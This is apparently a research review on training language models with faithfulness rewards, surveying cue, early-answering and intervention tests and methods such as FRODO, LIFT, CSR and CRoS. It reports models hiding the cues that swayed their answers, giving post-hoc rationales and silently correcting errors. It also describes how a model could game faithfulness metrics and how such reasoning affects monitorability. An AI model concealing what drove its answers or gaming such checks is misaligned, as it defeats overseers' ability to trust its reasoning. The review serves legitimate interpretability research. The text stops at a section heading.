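# Training Language Models with Faithfulness Rewards alongside Task or Helpfulness Rewards

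## What faithfulness means and how it can become a training signal

Large language models often give reasons along with their answers. Text that states these reasons is called a rationale, and a rationale that comes before the answer, where the model can use it in producing the answer, is a chain of thought. Developers usually train models with an outcome reward for correct final answers, or with scores from a reward model, a second model trained to predict how people would rate a response. Neither reward depends on whether the stated reasons are the ones that produced the answer. Several research groups have therefore added a faithfulness reward, a training signal based on a measure of how accurately the rationale reflects the way the model reached its answer.

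Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, give an example of the problem. A multiple-choice question asks which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. A model correctly picks A, Mississippian. The researchers then add a cue to the prompt, meaning a piece of information that suggests an answer. In this case, the cue is that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model then picks B, Hohokam, and explains that the Hohokam were associated with temple mounds and grew maize and squash. Because the explanation doesn't mention the professor, a reader would take the response for an ordinary mistake about archaeology. In a contrasting response, the model also picks B but writes that Mississippian seemed the best fit and that it should respect the professor's choice.

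### Faithfulness, plausibility and correctness

Faithfulness is the degree to which a rationale reflects what produced the answer. It differs from plausibility, which is how convincing the rationale is to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) argues that people cannot judge faithfulness by reading an explanation, because anyone who understood the model well enough to check the explanation would not need it. Human ratings of explanations therefore measure plausibility.

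Jacovi and Goldberg use an imaginary tool that highlights words in a model's input to show that an explanation can be useful without being faithful. The tool highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this tool because sensible-looking highlights accompany right answers, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached them. They also urge researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because an explanation simplifies the process it describes and so always loses something. This suits training, where a graded score is more useful than a binary one.

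Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. Both Hohokam responses are wrong, but only the one that mentions the professor reveals why. Conversely, a correct answer can come with unfaithful reasoning. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes a model that computes a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then adds 13 to the other two sides without comment and gets the right perimeter. Following the written steps would give a different number, so some unwritten computation must have produced the answer.

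Definitions differ on whether faithful reasoning must also be sound. Barez and colleagues require it to be, and *FaithRL* (2026) counts a step as faithful when evidence supports it. Under Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, an accurate record of bad reasoning is still faithful. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) also separates faithfulness from soundness and explains why this matters for training. A reward model receives only the text, so it cannot distinguish the actual reasoning from a plausible explanation made up afterwards, and it may even score the made-up explanation higher.

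### Causal dependence and disclosure

Researchers measure two kinds of faithfulness, and a rationale can have either without the other. Causal dependence means the answer changes when the rationale changes. Disclosure means the rationale names the inputs that influenced the answer.

The model's answer may well depend causally on the silent Hohokam rationale. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested rationales of this sort, which models had written under a professor cue without mentioning it. They put each rationale under the same prompt without the cue and measured how far the probability of the cued answer moved. A rationale with no causal effect would have left that probability unchanged. The shift differed reliably from zero for every combination of three small models and three question-answering datasets. To measure how much of the cue's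 effect bypassed the rationale, they also added the cue to the prompt while keeping a rationale written without it. The two effects were often similar in size, so part of the cue's influence passed through rationales that never mentioned it.

Disclosure without causal dependence is clearest when the rationale follows the answer. "I chose B because the professor did" may be true, but editing that sentence cannot change an answer the model has already given. The same can be true of a chain of thought if the prompt has determined the answer before the reasoning starts. Zaman and Srivastava note that a rationale can also mention a cue that had no effect on the decision, so a mention does not prove disclosure.

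Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, express the distinction through paths from the prompt P to the answer A. In faithful reasoning the information that decides the answer passes through the chain of thought C; in unfaithful reasoning some of it takes a shortcut from P straight to A. They set three requirements:

- Sufficiency: H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains once C is known, is low.
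- Completeness: I(P; A | C), the information about the answer that the prompt still adds once C is known, is near zero.
- Necessity: changing C changes A. This is causal dependence.

Completeness is close to disclosure but weaker. I(P; A | C), the information the prompt adds about the answer once the chain is known, can never exceed H(A | C), the uncertainty about the answer that remains given the chain. A chain that argues firmly for Hohokam leaves almost no uncertainty, so it passes the completeness test even if it never mentions the professor.

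The same paper shows that the two kinds of faithfulness are hard to measure together. On questions where a cue had changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged the cue in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%, according to judge models. But when Jia and colleagues blocked the answer's access to the chain of thought, Qwen3-8B's answers shifted less than DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B's. They concluded that this measure of necessity is biased and preferred one based on gradients, which ranked the models as they expected. However, they based that expectation on disclosure, and the same pattern would appear if Qwen3-8B really did disclose more and depend less on its chain of thought.

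### Four tests

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced the standard interventions on a chain of thought, which are deliberate changes made to see what else changes. In early answering, they cut the chain off after each sentence and have the model answer immediately. For example, a model asked for 5! answers 120 after writing out the full calculation, but may answer 50 if the chain is cut off after "5! = 1x2x3x4x5". If the answer changes, the reasoning counts as faithful because the missing text affected the answer. An unchanged answer suggests that the model had settled on it before writing the missing text.

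Results varied widely by task. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, which contains algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on ARC Easy, which contains school science questions. The model scored 96% on ARC Easy with or without a chain of thought, so it had little need for reasoning. A low score on this test can simply mean that the questions were easy. Results also depend on the model. In *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), MiniMax-M2.5 needed its reasoning even to classify one-word reviews, whereas three other models depended on theirs mostly when a review contained conflicting signals.

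The added-mistake test corrupts one sentence of the chain of thought and lets the model continue from there. In one AQuA question, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, which makes 7.2%. Lanham and colleagues changed the 24% in the chain of thought to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and settled on 4.67%. Here too, a changed answer counts as faithful. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) argues that early answering shows whether the model needs its reasoning, while an injected error shows whether wrong reasoning constrains what comes next. A model that notices the error, says so and fixes it will keep its answer and therefore score as unfaithful, even though most people would want it to do this.

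The filler test replaces the whole chain of thought with meaningless text such as "...". Zaman and Srivastava count the original chain as faithful if the answer then changes. Lanham and colleagues had used filler to test whether extra tokens help only by giving the model more computation. The filler did not raise accuracy, which is evidence against that idea for the model they tested.

The cue test measures disclosure. It applies only when the model answers A without the cue and switches to B, the answer the cue suggests, when the cue is added. A judge model then reads the rationale and counts it as faithful only if it says that the cue influenced the answer. In Chua and Evans's version, repeating the cue's words is not enough. Under the professor cue, DeepSeek-R1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length, passed 59% of the time, against 7% for its non-reasoning counterpart,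 DeepSeek-V3. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 newer open-weight reasoning models on 498 questions with six types of cue and found acknowledgement rates from 39.7% to 89.9%.

Two sources of error matter when the cue test is used in training. First, models sometimes switch answers by chance. This happened about 1% to 5% of the time in Chua and Evans's checks, while their cues caused switches in roughly 10% to 30% of cases. Second, the judge can be wrong. Zaman and Srivastava's judge agreed with their own labels 80% of the time, but its precision in spotting disclosure was 36% and its recall was 31%. Training with such a judge would often reward the wrong rationales.

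The tests also give conflicting results. Zaman and Srivastava found that more than 20% of the rationales that failed the cue test passed the filler test in many settings, and up to 60% did in one. Lanham and colleagues had warned that each of their tests can rule out one kind of failure but that none is conclusive.

### From a measure to a training signal

A measure can be a training signal once a program can compute it for large numbers of responses. The signals in use are of three kinds, depending on what the program compares.

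One kind of faithfulness measure intervenes on the rationale. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) use early answering to measure the causal importance of reasoning (CIR). They cut the rationale after every token, record the probability that the model would give its final answer at that point, and measure how far this is from the probability after the full rationale. CIR is the average of these distances, measured as Jensen–Shannon divergences. It is zero if the answer was just as likely from the start. A model could game CIR, raising the score without gaining the property it is meant to measure, by learning to give a wrong answer whenever its reasoning is cut short.

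Another kind of test checks consistency across inputs. If a model writes that it deferred to the professor, its answer should change when the professor backs a different option. If it writes that it based its answer on the archaeology, the same change should have no effect. These changed prompts are called counterfactual inputs, and *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) builds them from cues such as a fabricated answer key, a professor who opposes an option, or a user who offers an opinion. The cue test is a simple version with a single counterfactual input. The approach relies on what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A model can game this kind of test too, for instance by mentioning every suggestive detail in the prompt whether or not it affected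 the answer.

The remaining kind rewards agreement with an attribution method, a procedure that assigns each part of the input a share of responsibility for the output. A rationale earns a high reward if it stresses the parts with large shares. This needs no planted cue, but the reward is only as good as the attributions. One way to check them is to erase the words with the highest shares and see whether the model's decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg write that methods of this type assume that different parts of the input contribute independently, though they don't endorse the assumption. The words in "the professor is never right" clearly don't contribute independently.

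Three training methods can use these signals. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model imitates example texts, which a faithfulness measure can help select. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of responses and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one. The measure can be used to label which response is preferred.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a form of reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, receives a reward for each and becomes more likely to repeat the ones that did well. For each prompt GRPO samples a group of responses, known as rollouts, and gives each an advantage:

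advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes rollouts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of four rollouts are correct and earn 1, and the other two earn 0. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. If one correct rollout has a faithful rationale and the other an invented one, training reinforces both equally. Adding a bonus of 0.5 for the faithful rationale would raise that rollout's advantage to about 1.35 and lower the other correct rollout's to about 0.58. Addition is one of several ways to combine the two rewards.

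### Why an outcome reward is not enough

An outcome reward might still improve faithfulness as a side effect. Chua and Evans suggest that writing down relevant factors, such as a professor's opinion, could help a model weigh them and reach the right answer. Reinforcement learning would then favour disclosure even without a direct reward for it. The evidence on whether this happens is mixed.

Han, Lee and Do (2026), in *RFEval*, compared models at different stages of training. Their benchmark has 7,186 items across seven tasks, including code, mathematics, logic and legal decisions. For each item OpenAI's o3 wrote a piece of plausible but flawed reasoning that leads to a particular wrong answer. The researchers insert this text at the start of the model's own reasoning and let the model carry on. An evaluator model then extracts the position taken in the reasoning, in any explanation and in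 the final answer, both with and without the insertion. An item counts as faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Both outputs are consistent from start to finish, or openly identify the reason for any change of position.
- The insertion changes the position taken in the reasoning or in the answer.

Items where the flawed reasoning happens to agree with the model's own conclusion drop out, and coverage is the share that remains.

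Across 12 open-source reasoning models, 49.7% of the outputs were unfaithful. Most failures were inconsistencies after the insertion, such as returning to the original answer without acknowledging the change. Faithfulness scores were lowest for code (24%) and mathematics (28%) and highest for legal decisions (70%). Accuracy did not predict faithfulness once Han and colleagues controlled for model and task. They then tested two model families with publicly available versions from different stages of training. The table gives the percentage of faithful items, with coverage in brackets.

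| Training | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 (0.69) | 66 (0.42) |
| SFT only | 60 (0.74) | 61 (0.70) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 59 (0.54) | no result |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46 (0.72) | 51 (0.73) |

Adding reinforcement learning after SFT lowered the score by about 14 points in one model family and 10 in the other, at nearly the same coverage. Han and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which measures format and correctness but not whether the reasoning is consistent. To check this, they scored outputs of four DeepSeek-R1 models with a reasoning-step reward from the Open-R1 project. Inconsistent outputs received slightly higher rewards on average than consistent ones, 0.67 against 0.63.

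The comparison covers only two model families. Because the developers' training stages differ in more than the reward, it cannot show that the reward alone caused the drop. Reinforcement learning on its own left MiMo about where it started, though at lower coverage. The scoring rule, as written, also fails a model that spots the planted flaw, says so and returns to its original answer, because neither position has changed. If reinforcement learning makes models better at catching errors, this rule could account for some of the drop.

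Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B themselves, using an outcome reward on 40 puzzle-like tasks, and measured CIR before and after. CIR fell on 19 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18, which means that the answer was nearly fixed before the reasoning began. They also measured how often a separate model reached the same answer from the reasoning alone as from the reasoning and question together, and this agreement fell on 17 tasks. To find out why, they trained the same model to answer directly, without reasoning. On tasks where both measures ended low, this version did about as well as the one that reasoned, so the outcome reward had taught the model to solve those tasks without relying on its reasoning.

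On eight tasks where both measures had been close to zero, Yu and colleagues first used SFT to train the model on 64 worked explanations by o3-mini, with the final answers left out. CIR then rose to about 0.4 during reinforcement learning, compared with about 0.05 without the explanations. For MiMo, by contrast, SFT followed by reinforcement learning did worst. The two studies used different tests and tasks, and Yu and colleagues chose explanations that spelled out checkable steps. The order of training therefore probably matters less than what the model imitates.

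Disclosure can improve under an outcome reward, at least for a while. In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) trained two small reasoning models with GRPO and tracked how well a monitor could detect, mainly from the chain of thought, that a cue had influenced the answer. Their score multiplies the monitor's success rates on influenced and uninfluenced cases, so it runs from 0 to 1. It rose by 0.06 to 0.17 in the first 300 steps, depending on the training data. Over the next 500 steps, the change ranged from a gain of 0.09 to a loss of 0.04, and the loss came from training on mathematics alone. The early gains coincided with more uniform responses and more attention to the prompt, but Xiong and colleagues found no sign that the answers depended more on the reasoning than before.

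## Favouring reasoning steps whose alteration changes the answer

An outcome reward doesn't require a model's answer to depend on its reasoning, so several groups have trained for that dependence directly. They alter a step in the chain of thought, check whether the answer changes, and train the model so that its answer changes more often. This usually increases measured dependence, but it is less clear whether it improves the model's reasoning, because the altered steps are false or irrelevant and a careful reasoner would often disregard them.

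### FRODO: one model reasons and another answers

An early attempt, *Making Reasoning Matter* (Paul, West and colleagues, 2024), began with causal mediation analysis, which splits an effect into an indirect part that passes through an intermediate variable, here the chain of thought, and a direct part that bypasses it. For the question "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", GPT-4 wrote a variant about Neptune, along with reasoning for each version. The indirect effect is the drop in accuracy when a model gets the Vulcan question with the Neptune reasoning, and the direct effect is the drop when it gets the Neptune question with the Vulcan reasoning.

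On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths word problems, swapping the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 points but GPT-4's by only 21. Paul and colleagues read the outputs and found that GPT-4 treated the swapped steps as mistakes and carried on with correct ones, which made the stronger model look less faithful.

Their training method, FRODO, uses two small models. The inference module writes the reasoning. DPO teaches it to prefer correct chains of thought, which GPT-3 supplied, over irrelevant ones and over counterfactual ones that lead to a different answer. The reasoning module reads the question and the chain and gives the answer. Its loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

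- −log P(correct answer | question, correct chain), the usual loss for accuracy.
- −log P(wrong answer | question, counterfactual chain), which trains the model to give the wrong answer when the reasoning leads there.
- A margin-ranking term, which aims to keep the model's score for the correct answer higher after the correct chain than after the counterfactual one.

With 770-million-parameter models for both reasoning and answering, FRODO was 4.7 to 5.7 points more accurate on four question-answering benchmarks than supervised fine-tuning on chains of thought. With 3-billion-parameter models, the indirect effect on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require several facts, rose from 32.2 to 39.9. Without the counterfactual term, the indirect effect reached only 34.6. The term's large contribution is unsurprising, because it trains the model on something very close to the test. One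 model writes the reasoning and another answers, so the result shows how closely the answering model follows text it did not write.

### From FRIT to LIFT

In *FRIT*, Swaroop, Nallani and colleagues (2025) set out to train a single model on its own reasoning without human labels. A later version of their paper renames the method LIFT and changes most of the training. Both versions start by replacing one step of a chain of thought with an unrelated fact.

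The facts come from a collection of about 250,000 statements from the public database Wikidata and 100,000 arithmetic equations. A program groups the facts by meaning, finds the group closest to the step and picks a fact from it that is moderately similar to the step. The model rewrites that fact in the style of the original step, then continues reasoning from the altered step and answers again.

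Altering a reasoning step changes the answer much more often if the model then regenerates the later steps. If those steps are left unchanged, they often still contain the calculation that gives the answer, so the alteration has little effect. For Mistral-7B, an open-weight model, altering a step on GSM8K changed the answer 63% of the time when the model rewrote the later steps and 24% of the time when they stayed fixed.

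FRIT called a step causally important if altering it changed the answer. When a step was unimportant, the program deleted it and everything after it, and the model tried again until it reached the same answer as before. The finished chain became the preferred response in a DPO pair, and the rejected response was the original chain with one random step replaced by an irrelevant fact. Swaroop and colleagues made new pairs in each of three rounds because a step that the model relied on before an update might not matter afterward.

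The gains in dependence were small. On GSM8K, the share of important steps rose from 63.2% to 66.6% for Mistral-7B. In the other five combinations of model and benchmark, the gains were 1.5 points or less, close to or below the standard errors. Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K rose by more, from 35.0% to 42.6%, which Swaroop and colleagues attributed to greater faithfulness. A simpler explanation is that DPO taught the model to stay on topic, since every rejected chain contained an off-topic sentence. This would help accuracy even if the answer depended on the reasoning no more than before.

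FRIT's measure also gives higher scores to unstable models. The models sampled their text with some randomness, so an answer could change on a second attempt even if no step was altered. Mistral-7B answered 35% of GSM8K questions correctly before training, and 63% of its steps counted as important. Qwen3-8B answered 91% correctly, and 33% of its steps counted as important.

LIFT replaces this yes-or-no test with a graded score for each step:

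score = log p(a | q, r) − log p(a | q, r′)

q is the question, r is the original reasoning and a is the model's answer. The altered reasoning r′ contains the replaced step and the new continuation. Suppose the question asks how much money Jessie has left if she starts with 20 dollars and buys four packs of crayons at 2 dollars each. After its original reasoning, the model gives the answer 12 a probability of 0.90. The program then replaces "she spent 4 × 2 = 8 dollars" with the statement that 9 − 4 = 5. After the model continues from there, the probability of 12 falls to 0.09. The score, using natural logarithms, is −0.11 − (−2.41) = 2.30, which means the original answer has become ten times less likely. If the probability had fallen only to 0.85, the score would have been 0.06.

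LIFT keeps altered chains that score from 0.5 to 8, meaning the answer became between 1.6 and about 3,000 times less likely. The lower limit removes steps that hardly matter, and the upper limit probably removes cases where the continuation broke down. In the example above, LIFT would keep the chain that scored 2.30 and discard the one that scored 0.06.

The model then trains on 1,000 of these examples, each containing the disrupted reasoning followed by the correct answer. The loss weights the tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. A coefficient η sets the weight on the answer, so a larger η puts more emphasis on accuracy. FRIT used disrupted chains as examples of what to avoid, whereas LIFT has the model learn from them. Generating the data took about 24 hours for the larger models, and training took ten minutes.

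Swaroop and colleagues report higher faithfulness scores after LIFT across their models and benchmarks. They also varied the emphasis on accuracy by multiplying η by a factor λ, which is 1 by default. Setting λ to 0 removes all training on the answer. Each cell in the table shows the mean faithfulness score followed by accuracy. SVAMP is another set of arithmetic word problems.

| Model | λ | GSM8K | StrategyQA | SVAMP |
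|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0 | 2.29 / 0.24 | 0.83 / 0.66 | 2.69 / 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5 | 1.86 / 0.43 | 0.78 / 0.77 | 2.23 / 0.63 |
| Mistral-7B | 1 | 1.72 / 0.41 | 0.72 / 0.84 | 2.01 / 0.69 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 3.14 / 0.39 | 1.02 / 0.60 | 2.02 / 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 1.81 / 0.82 | 0.45 / 0.90 | 1.03 / 0.96 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1 | 1.33 / 0.87 | 0.45 / 0.91 | 0.98 / 0.95 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 1.40 / 0.77 | 0.66 / 0.83 | 1.24 / 0.87 |
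| Qwen3-4B | 0.5 | 1.36 / 0.86 | 0.54 / 0.90 | 1.02 / 0.87 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1 | 1.12 / 0.90 | 0.58 / 0.86 | 0.91 / 0.93 |

Swaroop and colleagues recommend λ = 1 as the setting that preserves accuracy, but with it Mistral-7B's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 0.50 to 0.41. With 300 to 480 test questions per benchmark, sampling error alone would rarely produce a drop that large. On the same benchmark, λ = 0.5 gave Mistral-7B a higher faithfulness score and slightly higher accuracy than λ = 1.

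The highest faithfulness scores came from the models that made the most mistakes. Without training on the answer, Qwen3-8B scored 3.14 on GSM8K but got only 39% of the questions right. At λ = 0.5 its accuracy was 82%. (The paper's text gives 87%, which is the figure for λ = 1.)

### What a higher LIFT score can mean

A model can raise its LIFT score by becoming more confident. Suppose that on a yes/no question it gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 after its original reasoning and 0.2 after the altered reasoning. The score is log 4, or 1.39. If training then makes the model more confident in both answers, the probabilities might become 0.94 and 0.06, and the score roughly doubles to 2.75. The model still answers "yes" after the original reasoning and "no" after the altered reasoning, so a count of changed answers would show no improvement.

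Swaroop and colleagues used two other scores to check that LIFT had not merely fitted its own measure. One alters a step but leaves the later steps unchanged, and the other is a graded form of early answering. Both improved, which is some evidence of transfer to other measures. But like LIFT's own measure, both start from log p(a | q, r), so all three would rise if the model became more confident in its original answer. This effect is small when the model is already confident, because raising the probability from 0.90 to nearly 1 adds only about 0.1 to the score. Beyond that, the score can rise only if the original answer becomes less likely after the alteration.

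In one example from the paper, Qwen3-4B had to judge whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a kind of fast dance music, at a funeral. The question included the information that funerals are somber and typically don't involve dancing, and that raves are energetic and upbeat. The model answered "True" both before and after LIFT. Its four reasoning steps all scored zero before training, and the three steps it gave after training scored about 3 each.

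Swaroop and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that the model's answer was fixed in advance, and the higher scores as a sign that the answer depended on the reasoning after training. But a probability cannot exceed 1, so a score of 3 means that replacing one sentence with an unrelated fact cut the probability of "True" to 5% or less, even though that conclusion follows from the question. The untrained model's zeros could mean that it was correctly deriving the answer from the question.

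The training examples also have conflicting effects, because the reasoning trains the model to continue from an irrelevant statement while the final answer trains it to get the question right anyway. LIFT keeps only chains where the alteration made the original answer less likely. If that answer was correct, training then makes it more likely again after the same disrupted reasoning, which lowers the faithfulness score. The table is consistent with this explanation, since all nine combinations of model and benchmark had their highest score at λ = 0. Part of the apparent trade-off between faithfulness and accuracy may therefore come from training the model to reach the correct answer despite its reasoning.

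### Swapping a plus for a minus

Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2025), in *Inducing Faithfulness in Structured Reasoning via Counterfactual Sensitivity*, put the alteration inside the training loss. Their method is called Counterfactual Sensitivity Regularization (CSR). The model writes a chain of thought T for a question X. A program then changes an operator, such as a plus sign to a minus sign, to make an invalid chain T′. The loss compares the probabilities of the possible answers Y after each chain:

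loss = −log p(correct answer | T, X) − λ · KL(p(Y | T, X) ‖ p(Y | T′, X))

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The minus sign in front of this term means that training pushes the distributions apart. The simplest version of CSR picks an operator at random. A more elaborate version trains a second model to choose the edits and uses a verifier to confirm that they make a valid chain invalid.

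The main measure is the share of correctly answered questions for which such an edit changes the answer. On GSM8K, this share was 22.4% after ordinary fine-tuning and 85.1% with CSR, while accuracy was 81.3% and 80.5% respectively. The increases were about as large on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents, and on the logic benchmark ProofWriter, and accuracy on both fell by less than a point. In a small trial on commonsense questions, where the edit swapped a verb for its opposite, such as "enters" for "exits", the share rose from 12.1% to 37.5%.

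A model could game this loss by changing its answer after any edit. Akter and colleagues checked for this by paraphrasing the reasoning, and report that most answers stayed the same. When they tried kinds of edits that the model had not seen in training, 64% to 76% of answers changed. The model could still learn to recognise an invalid equation and change its answer in response, because the loss rewards any change, whether or not the new answer follows from the edited reasoning. To do this, it would have to notice the error, and a model that notices an error could correct it instead.

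In the crayon problem from Akter and colleagues' paper, the original reasoning ends with "20 - 8 = 12", and the edit changes this to "20 + 8 = 12". An ordinary model still answers 12, while the CSR model answers 28. Akter and colleagues present this as proof that their model depends on its reasoning. But the edited line still gives 12 as its result, so the ordinary model's answer also agrees with the written reasoning. The CSR model followed the wrong operator to an answer that the question rules out, since someone who starts with 20 dollars and spends 8 can't have 28 left.

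### Following errors or correcting them

Von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) found in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* that models trained to reason at length usually handle such disruptions well. They collected correct chains of thought from nine open-weight models on 600 competition maths problems. They altered each chain at one of five points, deleted everything after the change and had the model continue from there eight times. One of their seven alterations, replacing a step with an unrelated Wikipedia paragraph, is close to what LIFT does. In most settings, the models still solved nearly all the problems in more than half of their attempts.

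While a 14-billion-parameter model was working on a problem about a two-digit number, its reasoning turned to slavery and the American Constitution. It wrote that this was irrelevant and went back to the problem. Given a false statement about multiples of nine, it wrote "that's not quite right" and returned to the conditions in the question. LIFT's score would be low in both cases.

Recovery also improved with model size. When von Recum and colleagues had the 32-billion-parameter QwQ-32B take over disrupted chains from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it solved 97% of the problems. The small model solved 67% when it took over from QwQ-32B. A training signal that favours changed answers would therefore tend to favour the weaker model's behaviour.

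Expressions of doubt such as "wait" seem to help models recover. They made up about 15% of sentences in unaltered reasoning and became more common straight after an alteration. When another model rewrote the reasoning in a more assertive style but kept the content the same, doubt fell to about 7% of sentences and accuracy dropped. Adding "Wait" after an alteration helped most when the model had started on an unrelated topic early in its reasoning, where it raised the recovery rate on logic problems by 20.5 percentage points. However, recovery made the reasoning longer. After a Wikipedia paragraph was inserted, the reasoning was on average more than three times as long as before.

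There is still a case for counting silent recoveries, like the one in Barez and colleagues' triangle example, as unfaithful. In *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024), researchers read each recovery by hand and called it unfaithful only if the model wrote nothing to identify the error. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), a search for silent corrections of models' own errors found them only on questions the models had probably seen during training.

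LIFT and CSR cannot distinguish silent corrections from open ones because they depend only on the answer. A reward that also depended on the continuation could penalise only the silent ones.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *CRoS*, tested how rewarding a model for answers that depend on its reasoning steps affects error correction. They used GRPO to train Gemma-3-4B, a small model from Google, on logic and number puzzles. Each version of the model received an outcome reward, and most also received a dependence reward for correct responses only.

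One of these rewards favoured reasoning in which inserting mistakes changed the answer. With it, 12% of responses contained self-correcting words such as "wait" or "actually", compared with 18% under the outcome reward alone. Counting keywords is a crude measure, but in Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, the share of steps that tried out a calculation also fell, from 80% to 31%. Accuracy on five unfamiliar kinds of puzzle was 43.0%, slightly above the 41.8% for the outcome reward alone, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the change.

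Rewards based on cutting the reasoning short did more damage. The average chain of thought shrank from 1,890 tokens to 350 or fewer, and accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles fell to 34.2%. Fewer than a third of the chains led step by step to the final answer. Yu, Chen and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to leave useful information out. An answer that is partly a guess is likely to change wherever the program cuts the reasoning. The model also acknowledged fewer of the cues that had changed its answer, 4.8% with an early-answering reward compared with 18.8% under the outcome reward.

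Their own method, CRoS, shuffles the reasoning steps without rewording them. The score is the log-probability of the answer after the original reasoning minus its average after several shuffles. CRoS ranks each question's correct rollouts by this score, then gives those near the top a bonus and those near the bottom a penalty. Accuracy on the unfamiliar puzzles rose to 46.8%, and the model acknowledged 34.0% of the cues.

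A frozen copy of the starting model computes the score, so the model in training cannot raise it by becoming more confident. The score therefore measures how much the starting model depends on the order of the steps, but the trained model may use the text differently. Shuffling the steps also changes the layout, so the reward may favour dependence on format as well as content.

The CRoS model was also the most easily swayed by cues, with a sycophancy rate of 0.218 compared with 0.139 for the outcome reward alone. It was less likely to decline questions it should not have answered. Yu, Chen and colleagues suspect that this results from causal dependence itself, because an answer that relies more on the reasoning is more affected by whatever the reasoning contains.

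### Edits that the model should follow

A model has less reason to ignore an altered step when a person has made the change on purpose. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a teacher who corrects one item on a grading checklist and expects the grade to change. The paper uses four benchmarks where a fixed rule turns an intermediate structure, like that checklist, into a decision, so every edit has exactly one correct result. In RiceChem, the model grades chemistry answers by marking statements true or false, and the grade is the sum of their weights. In AVeriTeC, the model checks a claim by answering yes/no questions. TabFact uses queries on a table, and CRUXEval uses step-by-step records of a running program.

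Their stricter measure, called the following score here, is the share of cases in which the model's original decision agrees with its own structure and its new decision agrees with the edited structure. Models often meet the first condition but not the second. On AVeriTeC, the decisions of Qwen-3 8B agreed with its own answers to the yes/no questions 72% of the time, but its following score was only 0.31.

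Somov and colleagues then trained two models with DPO, preferring responses that followed the edited structure over ones that kept the original decision. The table gives accuracy and the score for following the edited structure, before and after training.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy | Following score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B, RiceChem | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.52 → 0.73 |
| Qwen-3 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.63 → 0.92 | 0.31 → 0.29 |
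| Qwen-3 8B, TabFact | 0.46 → 0.79 | 0.19 → 0.26 |
| Qwen-3 8B, CRUXEval | 0.46 → 0.59 | 0.30 → 0.37 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, RiceChem | 0.17 → 0.34 | 0.27 → 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, AVeriTeC | 0.72 → 0.71 | 0.26 → 0.29 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, TabFact | 0.46 → 0.76 | 0.17 → 0.18 |
| Llama-3.1 8B, CRUXEval | 0.24 → 0.49 | 0.22 → 0.34 |

The largest gain, for Qwen-3 8B on RiceChem, came mostly from the model adding up its own checklist correctly more often. The share of original grades that agreed with the checklist rose from 63% to 86%. Among those cases, the model followed the edit 83% of the time before training (0.52 out of 0.63) and 85% afterwards (0.73 out of 0.86). On CRUXEval, the same calculation shows a clearer gain in following edits, from 55% to 62% for Qwen-3 8B and from 69% to 83% for Llama-3.1 8B.

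On AVeriTeC, Qwen-3 8B became far more accurate and more consistent with its own answers to the yes/no questions, but it followed edits no more often than before. Models can often judge these claims without the questions, and the 12 models studied averaged 82% accuracy that way. The training data may also have encouraged this shortcut, because some edits corrected a mistake in the structure. A model that already knows the right verdict responds to such an edit in the same way as one that follows it, so only edits that introduce an error can distinguish the two.

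Stronger instructions did not solve the problem either. When the prompt told Qwen-3 8B to treat the edited structure as the most authoritative evidence, its following score rose to 0.63 on RiceChem but fell to 0.21 on AVeriTeC. The best results came when Somov and colleagues had models pass the structure to an external program, which applied the rule and returned the decision. In most combinations of model and benchmark, this reduced the gap between agreement with the original structure and the following score to less than 0.03. The program receives only the structure, so the decision must depend on it.

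## Rewarding a model for naming what changed its answer

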